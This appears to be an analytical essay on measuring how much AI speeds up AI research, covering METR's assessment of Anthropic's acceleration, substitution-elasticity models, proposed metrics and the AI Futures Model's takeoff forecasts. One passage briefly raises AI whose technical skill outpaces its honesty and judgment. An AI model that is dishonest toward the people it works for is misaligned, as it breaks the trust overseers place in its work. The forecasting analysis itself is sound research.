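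An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, from April 2026, is compatible with this. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the measures showed clear acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, did best overall, with reasoning models improving 2 to 3 times as fast. Several other curves also did well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine an exact growth rate. The fourth measure, based on coding problems where models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

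OpenAI's history shows that a doubled slope is not in itself evidence of AI doing research. If reasoning training explains most of Anthropic's change and AI explains only 20%, AI's contribution in the first calculation drops from 1.72 to 1.18. METR may have seen evidence against this explanation in material it couldn't publish. Both explanations could also be partly true, because large-scale reinforcement learning takes a lot of engineering, which AI agents can help with.

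Future scores should help show whether Anthropic's trend changed because of its training method or because AI helped with research. OpenAI's trend was roughly straight after its break in 2024, so Anthropic's should be too if the training method caused the change. If AI's help with research caused it, the trend should keep getting steeper as the models improve. One year of noisy scores is not enough to tell which is happening.

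Google is an imperfect comparison for Anthropic, but its staff also rely heavily on AI. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) covers an October report in which Google DeepMind found no significant speedup in its own progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment. If AI coding help were enough to speed up a leading company by 1.6 times, some of that speedup should have appeared at Google, unless Anthropic's internal models were much better or its staff used them more effectively.

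Google's position has since become less clear. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview from late November in which Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. He may have been thinking of newer models than those the October report covered. But his remark is not a measurement, and AI could be a major factor in gains while the overall pace stays steady, if other sources of progress have slowed.

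### What Anthropic has told the public

According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic's official threshold for this kind of acceleration has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities advancing twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than compute or other inputs. In early 2026, the company's published reasoning mostly did not address this kind of acceleration. METR (2026) criticised the February risk report for overlooking the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation.

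Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report, in which the central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

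METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Chan and Huamani, the reviewers also said that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Anthropic's public sentence was probably accurate by the company's own central estimate, but outsiders could not tell from it whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2, which are very different starting values for a takeoff model.

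Later statements put Anthropic closer to the threshold. Mowshowitz recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out about six weeks before METR's assessment, gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Cotra believes that Anthropic has already met it. Whether it has depends partly on the baseline. METR compares the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate in the past. METR also warns that its historical period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the company's best earlier stretch was 20% faster than that average, an acceleration of 1.9 falls to about 1.6, which is below the threshold. Whether Anthropic meets the requirement about causes depends on the 80% figure, which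 is even harder to verify.

### Those who had expected less

The assessment surprised several people who follow the subject closely. Cotra called it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, and some forecasters shortened their timelines, as Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his own. He thought that companies had been describing such an acceleration for months, and that anyone who changed their mind a great deal had given those statements too little weight. That is a fair criticism of people who ignored the statements, but a company preparing to sell shares has a financial interest in how its progress is seen, and METR did not.

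In Anthropic's response, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them on commercial grounds.

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central figures give a multiplier of 1.61. When METR included all developers' models, it found an acceleration of 1.4, which lowers the multiplier to 1.30. Tadepalli's correction for experimental compute lowers it to 1.31 even if the acceleration is 1.9. Either adjustment alone brings the multiplier to about the top of Greenblatt's range, and both together would put it near the bottom.

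## Why one measured speedup fits many automated fractions

Even if better data settled these disagreements and showed that AI gives a company's researchers a labor uplift of exactly 1.5, a modeller couldn't calculate the automated task fraction from that figure alone. Under the fixed-proportions formula, the uplift is 1.5 if AI does a third of the researchers' earlier work instantly, makes half of it three times as fast, or makes two thirds of it twice as fast.

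The difference matters for forecasts. If everything AI now helps with took no time, the uplift would stay at 1.5 if AI helps with a third of the work, but would rise to 2 if it helps with half and to 3 if it helps with two thirds.

The implied share also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 under fixed proportions. At an elasticity of 1, the uplift is s^f, where s is the speedup and f is the share of earlier work time that AI affects. An uplift of 1.5 from work that is 3 times faster then implies a share of ln 1.5 / ln 3, or about 37%, compared with 50% under fixed proportions. The table gives the share for other cases with the same uplift.

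| Speedup on affected work | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 63% | 58% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 43% | 37% | 25% |
| 10 | 37% | 27% | 18% | 6% |
| Unlimited | 33% | 18% | Near 0% | Near 0% |

Defining the fraction as the share of earlier work time that AI saves avoids part of the problem. Under fixed proportions, an overall speedup of 1.5 then always implies a fraction of one third (1 − 1/1.5), however much faster the affected work becomes. This no longer holds once people can reallocate their effort. The same overall speedup implies a saving of 25% if the affected work is 3 times faster and the elasticity is 1, but only 5% if the work is 10 times faster and the elasticity is 2.

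### From a fraction to a speedup

Going the other way is no easier. The next table shows the labor uplift when AI affects half of earlier work time.

| Speedup on affected work | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.31 | 3.16 | 5.50 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 4.00 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

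A fraction of 50% is therefore compatible with almost no speedup, with a doubling, or with much more if bottlenecks are weak. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) gives general limits on the uplift, which lies between the fixed-proportions result and s itself if people spend their time well. These limits are close together when s is 1.1, so the elasticity hardly matters, but they are far apart when s is 10. The elasticity therefore becomes more important as AI improves.

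Modellers must make assumptions to convert an automated task fraction into a speedup, or the reverse. METR's simple timelines model starts from a guess that AI could automate 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026, and converts this to an uplift of 1.33 to 2. The conversion depends on the model's assumptions that tasks are done in fixed proportions and that AI is so fast that automated tasks never cause delays. The model then applies a labor exponent of about 0.1 to 0.35, which gives a progress multiplier of 1.03 to 1.27 for the same range of fractions. These exponents are lower than Greenblatt's, partly because they apply to having more workers rather than faster ones.

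Kwa (2026) makes the opposite conversion, saying that an uplift of about 3.5 basically requires AI to automate more than 90% of coding. If coding previously took half of work time and the elasticity is 1, coding would have to be about 12 times faster to produce that uplift, which would save 92% of the time per unit of code. But if AI also made all other work twice as fast, coding would need to be only about 6 times faster, which would save 84%.

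### Jones's model of AI in research

The economist Benjamin Jones built a model that keeps these quantities separate. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research in any field as a set of tasks that people or machines can do. Three things determine how much AI speeds it up: the share of tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. The rate of progress is proportional to

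[average over all tasks of (task output)^θ]^(1/θ)

Here θ is a negative number that sets how strong the bottlenecks are. The more negative it is, the more the weakest task determines the result. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − θ), so θ = −1 means an elasticity of 0.5.

In the model, a lab has a fixed budget, buys labor and machines at given prices, and uses a machine for a task only where that is cheaper than paying a person. The result is a rate of progress per research dollar, which is closer to a progress multiplier than to a labor uplift. With θ = −1, the rate of progress rises by a factor of

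[k × (1 − r(1 − γ)) / (γ√λ) + r(1 − k)]^(−2)

In this formula, γ is the share of tasks that machines did at the start and k is their share of spending. The changes are λ, the factor by which machine productivity rises, and r, the share of people's current tasks that people keep.

Jones's main example has machines doing half of all tasks at the start and accounting for a third of spending. With those values, several quite different changes would make research 1.5 times faster:

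- AI takes over none of people's tasks, but machines become 5 times as productive at what they already do.
- AI takes over a fifth of people's tasks, and machines become twice as productive.
- AI takes over 55% of people's tasks, and machines become no more productive.

Many combinations of automated fraction and machine productivity also produce a tenfold acceleration, the case that most interests Jones. Machines have to become roughly 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60% of people's tasks, but only about 10 times as productive if it takes over 80%. If AI takes over less than about half, no level of machine productivity gives a tenfold acceleration. Jones concludes that the breadth of automation matters more than exceptional performance at a few tasks.

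In the same example, infinite productivity at every task that machines already do makes progress only 2.25 times as fast. If AI does just half of those tasks, progress is only 1.44 times as fast, because the rest depend on equipment such as telescopes and particle accelerators. AI research similarly depends on the chips that run experiments, which a better coding agent doesn't replace.

The numbers themselves shouldn't be used in a takeoff model. The one-third share of spending comes from US and OECD data on research in general, and leading AI companies probably spend far more of their budgets on chips. The formula also gives only the initial jump in the pace of progress.

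### The worst-measured quantity

The strength of bottlenecks has the weakest evidence of Jones's three quantities. Capability tests and company records provide some evidence about the share of tasks, and trials provide some about speed, though both kinds of evidence have problems. For bottlenecks, Jones relies mainly on a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which estimated θ at about −1 in the median field. That study used variation in the researchers, not in their machines, so its estimate may not apply to AI.

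Jones also notes from experience that a computer can invert a large matrix in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence against very easy substitution, but a small task share could also explain the slow progress. If such calculations would otherwise take 2% of the work, making them 5 million times faster gives an uplift of only 1.36 at an elasticity of 1. The example doesn't distinguish a strong bottleneck from a small share, and modellers face the same difficulty with AI.

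The evidence closer to AI research is limited. Kwa's lower bound on the elasticity between code and other work, 0.5, matches Jones's median, but it depends on researchers spending their time sensibly. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) discusses a much lower value, 0.25, for the elasticity between what machines produce and human validation of it. At that value the two are close to perfect complements, so speeding up production alone adds little output. Both figures could be right, because they describe different pairs of activities. Extra code might partly replace careful thought about which experiment to run and still be useless until someone checks it. A model with a single elasticity averages over such differences, and nobody has measured what the average should be.

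Jones suggests estimating θ by experiment. Researchers would split a project into many tasks, vary the effort or skill put into some of them, and measure how much the final result changes. They could build on benchmarks such as PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. But replicating a paper doesn't include choosing what to study, so the experiment might understate the bottlenecks in original research.

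### Measurements that would separate the cases

Records of how researchers spend their time would help most, provided that they cover the periods before and after AI. The share before AI is f. If the speedup s is also known, the change in the share reveals the elasticity:

elasticity = 1 + ln(odds after / odds before) / ln s

The odds are the time spent on the affected work divided by the time spent on everything else. Suppose coding used to take half of researchers' time and is now 3 times faster. If it now takes 25% of their time, the elasticity is 0 and the uplift is 1.5. If it still takes 50%, the elasticity is 1 and the uplift is 1.73. If it now takes 75%, the elasticity is 2 and the uplift is 2.

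Researchers' time is easy to misclassify. If they spend 25% of it writing code and another 25% checking AI-written code, leaving out the checking would lower the estimated elasticity from 1 to 0. Cunningham also warns against assuming a constant elasticity when speedups are large. If gold became 99% cheaper, people would use it for many more things, so their purchases at today's price are a poor guide to how much they would gain.

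A modeller also needs the speedup for each type of task, measured on a representative sample. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) shows what can go wrong, using Tamkin and McCrory's estimate that Anthropic's Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for types of task that make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time those tasks took by 80%, a fivefold speedup. They assumed an elasticity of 1. With the same data, an elasticity of 0 would give a gain of about 10%, and 2 would give 44%.

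METR mainly objects that the fivefold speedup comes from the requests people chose to send to Claude. Someone whose job includes writing memos may ask for help only with the memos that Claude can write quickly. If people shift towards such requests within each type of task, even an enormous speedup on the requests is consistent with a tiny gain in value. Using finer task categories would reduce this problem, as would sampling tasks from project plans instead of chat records.

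The third measurement, of how much people produce when they lose access to AI, would measure the labor uplift directly and check the other two. If time records and speedups imply an uplift of 1.61, a team without AI should produce about 62% as much valuable work as a similar team with it. If it produces 80% as much, the uplift is only 1.25, and people have probably been using AI for work of little value. The comparison should measure the value of the work because, as Epoch AI points out, engineers without AI would build less or build differently. Taking AI away from one activity at a time, such as coding or data analysis, would show where the gain comes from.

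A short withdrawal could overstate or understate how much AI helps. People who have organised their work around AI may do worse without it than people who never had it. They may also postpone the tasks that AI helps with most, which would hide some of the loss.

Few researchers would agree to a long withdrawal of AI, but Cunningham suggests a milder test that makes AI slower or more annoying to use, for example by requiring five minutes of CAPTCHA puzzles before each task. People would then drop the tasks that weren't worth much to them. Varying the delay would also show how demand for AI changes with the time needed to use it, without assuming a constant elasticity.

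### Which proposed metrics bear on which input

Two groups have listed what companies and governments should track. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The table shows how the most relevant proposals relate to the two inputs.

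| Measurement | Proposed by | Use for the automated fraction | Use for the progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Both | Shows what AI could do | Little |
| Same tasks for people, AI, and people with AI | Chan and colleagues | Shows where AI does better alone | Gives speedups by type of task |
| Researchers' use of time | Chan and colleagues | Gives the weight of each activity | Helps to estimate bottlenecks |
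| Size and sophistication of delegated tasks | Toner and colleagues | Shows what AI does in practice | Little |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Chan and colleagues | Covers work that coding data miss | Little |
| Split of research spending | Both | Indirect sign of automation | Little |
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | Both | Little | Measures progress from all causes |

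The lists of metrics are better suited to estimating the automated fraction than the speedup. Ten of the 14 metrics from Chan and colleagues concern the extent of automation, and the other four concern only human oversight of AI. Five of the ten also concern AI progress, but most of those five serve mainly to compare safety research with other research or to reveal differences between researchers. Only the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance directly tracks the overall pace of AI progress, and it doesn't show whether AI, new data or better human ideas caused the improvement.

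Spending data are also ambiguous. A company's spending on computing could rise relative to salaries because AI is replacing researchers or because the company is training larger models. Headcount can be misleading too. Human labor may become more valuable until AI can do everything, so companies might hire more people even as automation increases.

The CSET workshop marked three indicators as both especially valuable and feasible to collect now: AI's performance on long tasks, measurements of research progress, and researchers' impressions. It considered the size and sophistication of delegated tasks valuable but didn't mark it as easy to measure. Neither list includes having people do their normal work without AI, although the team comparison does something similar on set tasks.

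Participants at the workshop disagreed about whether such data would settle much. Toner and colleagues describe four ways automation could go. In two of them, AI does a growing share of research, and the gains either compound into explosive growth or fade because each improvement contributes too little to the next. In the third, the tasks AI can't do hold back everything else. In the fourth, progress keeps creating new kinds of work for people, so they remain essential even though AI could do nearly everything on an old task list.

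All four can look alike early on. People who expect fast progress attribute the tasks AI can't do to temporary gaps in its tools, while people who expect slow progress think the automated tasks were unusually easy. Measuring the automated share, the speedup and the bottlenecks would establish what AI contributes today, but not which group is right about the remaining tasks.

### The case for each input

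The main advantage of an automated fraction is that people can test it one task at a time. If two evaluators disagree about whether AI can debug a training run, they can look at the same runs. A list of tasks also shows what is left for people to do, which a modeller needs to know to judge how much more the speedup could grow.

However, the fraction becomes a worse input as it approaches 100%. Under fixed proportions, if AI does its share instantly, going from 50% to 55% raises the uplift from 2 to 2.2, while going from 90% to 95% raises it from 10 to 20. Similarly, Chan and colleagues argue that automating a single remaining bottleneck, such as setting the direction of research, could greatly accelerate progress but barely change the metrics.

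A progress multiplier is closer to what a takeoff model is meant to predict. It already reflects today's bottlenecks, so modelers don't have to estimate an elasticity to get the starting value. METR's note on its simple timelines model also argues that rough estimates of uplift could give much tighter ranges than time horizons do. In the AI Futures Model, changing a single parameter for whether growth in time horizons accelerates could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

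A measured change in the pace of progress reflects other causes as well as AI's help, and these are hard to separate. The multiplier also doesn't show which tasks AI has yet to speed up. It could be the same at a company whose AI has already sped up every task it can and at one whose AI has just begun to help with most of the work.

A company that measured both the automated fraction and the overall speedup could check them against each other. With an elasticity of 0.5 and Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55, research should advance about 1.6 times as fast as without AI if AI makes half of the work 10 times faster. A measured multiplier of 1.2 would mean that at least one of those figures was wrong, and time records or a partial withdrawal of AI could help the company find out which.

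## Putting the evidence into a takeoff forecast

The AI Futures Model contains both an automated fraction and a progress multiplier, so evidence about either can be used to calibrate it. Its calibration relied on time horizons in December 2025, mainly on coding speedups in August 2026, and on METR's estimate of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's progress in November 2026. The forecast dates moved by years, partly because of new evidence and partly because of how the evidence was used.

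### December 2025: time horizons

The model needs a value for how capable AI must be before it can do all of a company's coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* initially set this value by extrapolating METR's time horizons, guessing what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and taking the effective compute at which the trend reached that horizon.

Kokotajlo's median guess for the horizon was three years at an 80% success rate, and his doubling time was 5.5 months. If the best model today has an 80% horizon of one hour (an invented figure) and a working year has 2,000 hours, reaching three years takes about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months.

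Nobody knows whether three years is the right requirement. Kokotajlo asked whether a one-month horizon might be enough or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed. In the example, those two horizons are more than ten doublings apart, which is nearly five years at his doubling time.

The assumed shape of the trend matters just as much. The authors preferred a curve that grows faster than an exponential. If AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, the horizon must become infinite at some date, which cannot happen under a steady exponential. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the 12.6 doublings take 40 months instead of 69, and the horizon becomes infinite after 55 months.

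When Kokotajlo replaced the faster curve with a plain exponential and left his other settings alone, the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, which is closer to the recent trend, the exponential gave 2030. METR's range of 2028 to 2049 comes from changing the same assumption about the curve's shape.

Past data do little to settle this. Horizons had been growing faster since 2024, which fits the steeper curve. But Kokotajlo noticed that other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones with no theoretical reason to curve upwards. He thought a more likely cause was that companies had rapidly increased the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, which they could not keep doing at the same pace.

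*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) keeps the method but changes the inputs. Based on METR's revised tasks and newer models, Kokotajlo cut his doubling time to 4 months and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

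In the example with a one-hour horizon, these two changes shorten the wait from 69 months to 44. The faster doubling accounts for 19 months of the difference and the lower requirement for 6. METR's data support the faster doubling, but the lower requirement is based on one person's impression of a model.

### August 2026: coding speedups

Kokotajlo had written in December that he would rather extrapolate coding speedups if someone had measured them well every six months. Nobody had done so by August, but Lifland and colleagues had enough rough estimates to try the extrapolation. They expected less disagreement about the coding speedup at the Automated Coder milestone than about the time horizon there, and they thought the speedup's growth was closer to exponential than the time horizon's.

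Their simple version has three inputs: the coding speedup today (u), the doubling time of the gain (D), and the speedup at the Automated Coder (A). The wait is

months = D × log₂[(A − 1) / (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians of 2, 5 months and 20 give a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months. Lifland and colleagues count from August 2026 and get May 2028. The table shows the wait in months for other values of u and D. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, and the 7-month doubling time comes from what METR's survey respondents recalled about the past year.

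| Coding speedup today | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 | 44 | 62 |
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 46 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 19 |

Halving the estimate of today's gain always adds one doubling time to the wait. Changing the doubling time scales the whole wait, so it matters most to people who think AI's help is still small. Shortening the doubling time from 5 months to 3.5 brings the date forward by 6 months if today's speedup is 2 and by 10 months if it is 1.2.

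The end point matters less. The full model gives a median speedup of 32 at the Automated Coder, but the simple version uses 20 because the full model leaves out the possibility that AI does some coding tasks less efficiently than people. Using 32 instead would add less than four months.

Running the formula backwards gives a rough test of the doubling time. If the speedup was 2 in August 2026 and the gain had been doubling every 5 months, the speedup was about 1.08 in February 2025, when METR's first developer trial began. A doubling time of 7 months implies 1.17, and one of 3.5 months implies 1.03. The trial's upper limit on the task speedup was 0.98, which weakly favors the shorter doubling times. The evidence is weak because staff at AI companies may already have been gaining more than the open-source developers in the trial.

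### How a speedup sets the automated fraction

The authors assume exponential growth in the gain, rather than in the speedup itself, partly because of how their full model treats automation. The link is easiest to see under simpler assumptions than theirs. Suppose coding tasks come in fixed proportions and AI does its share x instantly. The speedup is then 1/(1 − x), and the gain is

1/(1 − x) − 1 = x/(1 − x)

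The right-hand side is the odds that AI can do a randomly chosen coding task. If the automated share is a logistic function of capability, those odds grow exponentially with capability. So if capability rises at a constant rate, the gain doubles at regular intervals.

Under these assumptions, a speedup of 2 means that AI can do 50% of coding tasks. With a doubling time of 5 months, the share rises to 67% after 5 months, 80% after 10, 89% after 15 and 95% after 21, when the speedup reaches 20. A modeller who starts from a speedup of 1.2 assumes that AI can do only 17% of coding tasks today.

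The full model differs in two ways. People and AI can partly substitute for each other, so a given speedup implies a different share of tasks automated. The logistic curve levels off above 100%, so AI reaches full automation at a definite level of capability instead of only approaching it. The doubling time therefore gets shorter as the Automated Coder approaches.

The coding part of the model has three free settings: how much AI speeds up coding now, how coding tasks are spread between easy and hard, and how capable AI must be to do all of them. In December, time horizons determined the third. In August, the model took the doubling time of the gain as an input instead and calculated the required capability. The spread of task difficulty remains a matter of judgment. If there are a few very hard tasks, AI could do most coding for years before it could do all of it, and today's speedup is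 weak evidence about whether such tasks exist.

### Three methods and three forecasters

The August version kept time horizons as one of three ways to date the Automated Coder and added company revenue as another. Revenue at the leading AI company had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the August version extrapolated this relationship to the revenue expected at the Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. Partly for that reason, the forecast assumed revenue would grow fivefold to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had been growing tenfold.

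Kokotajlo took some confidence from getting nearly the same date with all three methods, but he had chosen the inputs for all three. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried to choose the values before looking at the results.

The three forecasters also used the same model and read the same evidence but reached very different dates. The table gives their overall forecasts for the Automated Coder, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

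| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Some of the gap comes from adjustments outside the model. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He had done the same with the group's first model, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030. He now thinks the later date was better. Halstead raised the possibility that the speedup will grow more slowly if AI's technical skill improves faster than its honesty and judgment. Better measurements of today's coding speedup would reduce the disagreement about inputs but not these doubts about the model.

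### November 2026: keeping the runs that match

Three months later, Lifland and colleagues changed their main evidence again. They combined METR's central figures for Anthropic and estimated that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a figure that high by November at less than 4%.

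The forecast comes from running the model many times, each time drawing new values for its uncertain settings. It accounts for METR's estimate by using only the runs in which AI multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7 in November 2026. If Kokotajlo's forecast had consisted of 10,000 runs, fewer than 400 would have reached that level.

Another focus was the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Its median date in the remaining runs was February 2027.

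Filtering treats the 1.7 as a fact, but METR called its figures very uncertain. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a forecaster gave a 4% chance that the true figure was at least 1.7, and that METR had a 60% chance of producing an estimate like this if the figure was that high and a 10% chance if it was lower. After reading METR's assessment, the forecaster should raise the 4% to only 20%. A forecaster who had started at 15%, to allow for flaws in the model, should now be at about 51%. The case for a large update therefore depends partly on the original 4% having been too confident, which is plausible given how often this group has had to revise its model.

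The filter also can't show which settings were wrong. According to METR, the model has 33 parameters, compared with 8 in METR's simpler one. Many combinations of 33 parameters can produce the same 1.7 but lead to different dates afterwards. In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. METR's estimate doesn't directly measure research taste. The model reached that level because better taste was one of the few ways it could produce so much acceleration.

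A second measurement helps separate the possibilities. When the authors also required a figure of 1.2 in May 2026, the remaining runs gave later dates. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means the gain above 1 doubled about every 3.3 months, which is faster than any doubling time the authors used in August. Many of the runs that matched only the November figure must have been growing faster still. A modeller who starts from a progress multiplier should therefore try to enter two dated values instead of one.

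### Which multiplier to enter

METR's central figures support either 1.7 or about 1.6, depending on the calculation method. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about experimental compute. If Anthropic increased experimental compute faster than the AI Futures Model assumes, the model would attribute the resulting progress to AI and overestimate AI's abilities.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, uses Greenblatt's formula to calculate the effect of doubling experimental compute relative to its trend. The doubling would by itself make algorithms improve 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. Because algorithms account for two thirds of progress, overall AI progress would be 1.24 times as fast.

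The simple August formula shows how much this could change a forecast. Suppose AI speeds up only coding, coding used to take half of research time, and the elasticity of substitution is 1. METR's central figures imply a labor uplift of about 3.1, and squaring that gives a coding speedup of 9.6. With a doubling time of 5 months, the Automated Coder is then about 6 months away. If experimental compute rose in proportion to labor, the uplift is only 1.85, the coding speedup is 3.4, and the Automated Coder is 15 months away. The same measured acceleration therefore gives dates nine months apart, and Anthropic could settle which is more accurate by publishing one series of figures on compute.

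### Comparing the dates

Lifland and colleagues didn't rely on the filter alone. The table shows the dates they obtained for the Superhuman AI Researcher from each method.

| Method | Main evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Keep model runs with a figure of 1.7 | METR's estimate of AI's effect on Anthropic's progress | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent rise in research taste | Recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
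| Extend the growth in AI's effect per index point | Capability scores, with or without staff surveys | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Share of research tasks at each level | Late 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labor uplift | Anthropic staff's own estimates | Mid-2028 |

They also used a small model by Davidson, which gives superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep speeding up its own progress through better software alone. A Superhuman AI Researcher would then arrive sometime in 2027. The result assumes this feedback loop, which other forecasters dispute, so it can't be evidence that the loop exists.

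Self-reported uplift gives the latest date, even though people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. This is partly because the authors extend the reported uplift as a plain exponential, whereas the filtered model also includes the effect of AI speeding up its own improvement. They think the exponential is probably too cautious and the reports may be too optimistic. These errors push the date in opposite directions, so mid-2028 could be about right because they cancel out.

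The extrapolation of research taste has no feedback either. It assumes that progress stays at its recent, faster pace, and it still gives a date in 2027. This forecast depends much less on METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, but it does require the faster pace to last. If a change in training method produced a temporary improvement, the extrapolated line is too steep.

Automation levels are the closest measure in the table to an automated task fraction, but forecasts from them depend heavily on the curve used. For illustration, a straight line through the February and August 2026 values for level 4 of Anthropic's scale (about 1% and 26%) reaches 100% in February 2028. A logistic curve through the same values reaches 92% in February 2027 and 99% by about June 2027. Neither curve gives a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, because that milestone requires AI to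 work without the human supervision that level 4 still involves.

The dates run from February 2027 to mid-2028, but this range understates the uncertainty because each row gives only a central estimate, which could shift by many months with different inputs. The gap between the first and last rows also reflects both the different evidence and the addition of feedback. To isolate the effect of the evidence, a modeller would have to run the same model several times and change only the evidence that sets its starting value.

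### Explaining the miss

The authors tried to work out why their August forecast had given so little weight to what METR found. They considered both wrong settings and missing mechanisms, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

It is hard to say how far the forecast should move, because three different explanations would have produced the same surprise in November. If AI helps research more at each level of coding ability than the model assumed, the effect should grow as coding improves, and the early dates make sense. If the model left out a one-time source of progress, such as a better training method, progress over the next year should be less dramatic. If METR's 80% is too high, the August model may not have been far wrong.

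A comparison with *AI 2027* shows how much the group's view changed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. In August, AI's contribution to research was well behind most other measures, but in November they described it as five months ahead of the scenario. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press account, they reproduced the scenario's rough trend with their model and found that it reached 1.7 only around April 2027.

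AI's help at Anthropic probably grew between August and November, but METR's assessment covered progress since October 2025, so some of the acceleration must have predated the August forecast. Much of the change between the two estimates therefore came from learning about the past. A modeller who plotted them as two points on a curve would show a far steeper rise than the company experienced.

### Counting one company several times

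Most of the evidence in these forecasts comes from Anthropic. Its staff surveys influenced Kokotajlo's coding speedup and its doubling time, and its capability scores supplied the correction from 2 months to 3.5. In November, the automation levels, the self-reported uplift and nearly everything METR examined also came from Anthropic. One method in the table combines the staff estimates with capability scores, so its agreement with the others is partly automatic.

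This makes the forecasts look more certain than they are. Suppose five methods each have a typical error of 8 months. If the errors are independent, the average of the five has a typical error of about 3.6 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average has a typical error of about 7 months, so using five methods instead of one reduces the error by only about 1 month.

Shared judgment has the same effect. Kokotajlo lengthened his doubling time to 5 months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, and he used one of Greenblatt's estimates when choosing today's speedup. That is sensible for a personal forecast, but it means that agreement among the three does not count as three separate findings.

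Focusing on Anthropic is reasonable when the question is when the first company will automate its research, because the fastest company matters most. But the company that appears fastest may appear so partly because of noise in the measurements, and its measured pace would then tend to fall in later measurements. Including Google DeepMind's report of no significant speedup would make the average less extreme, but it wouldn't show whether Anthropic is really different.

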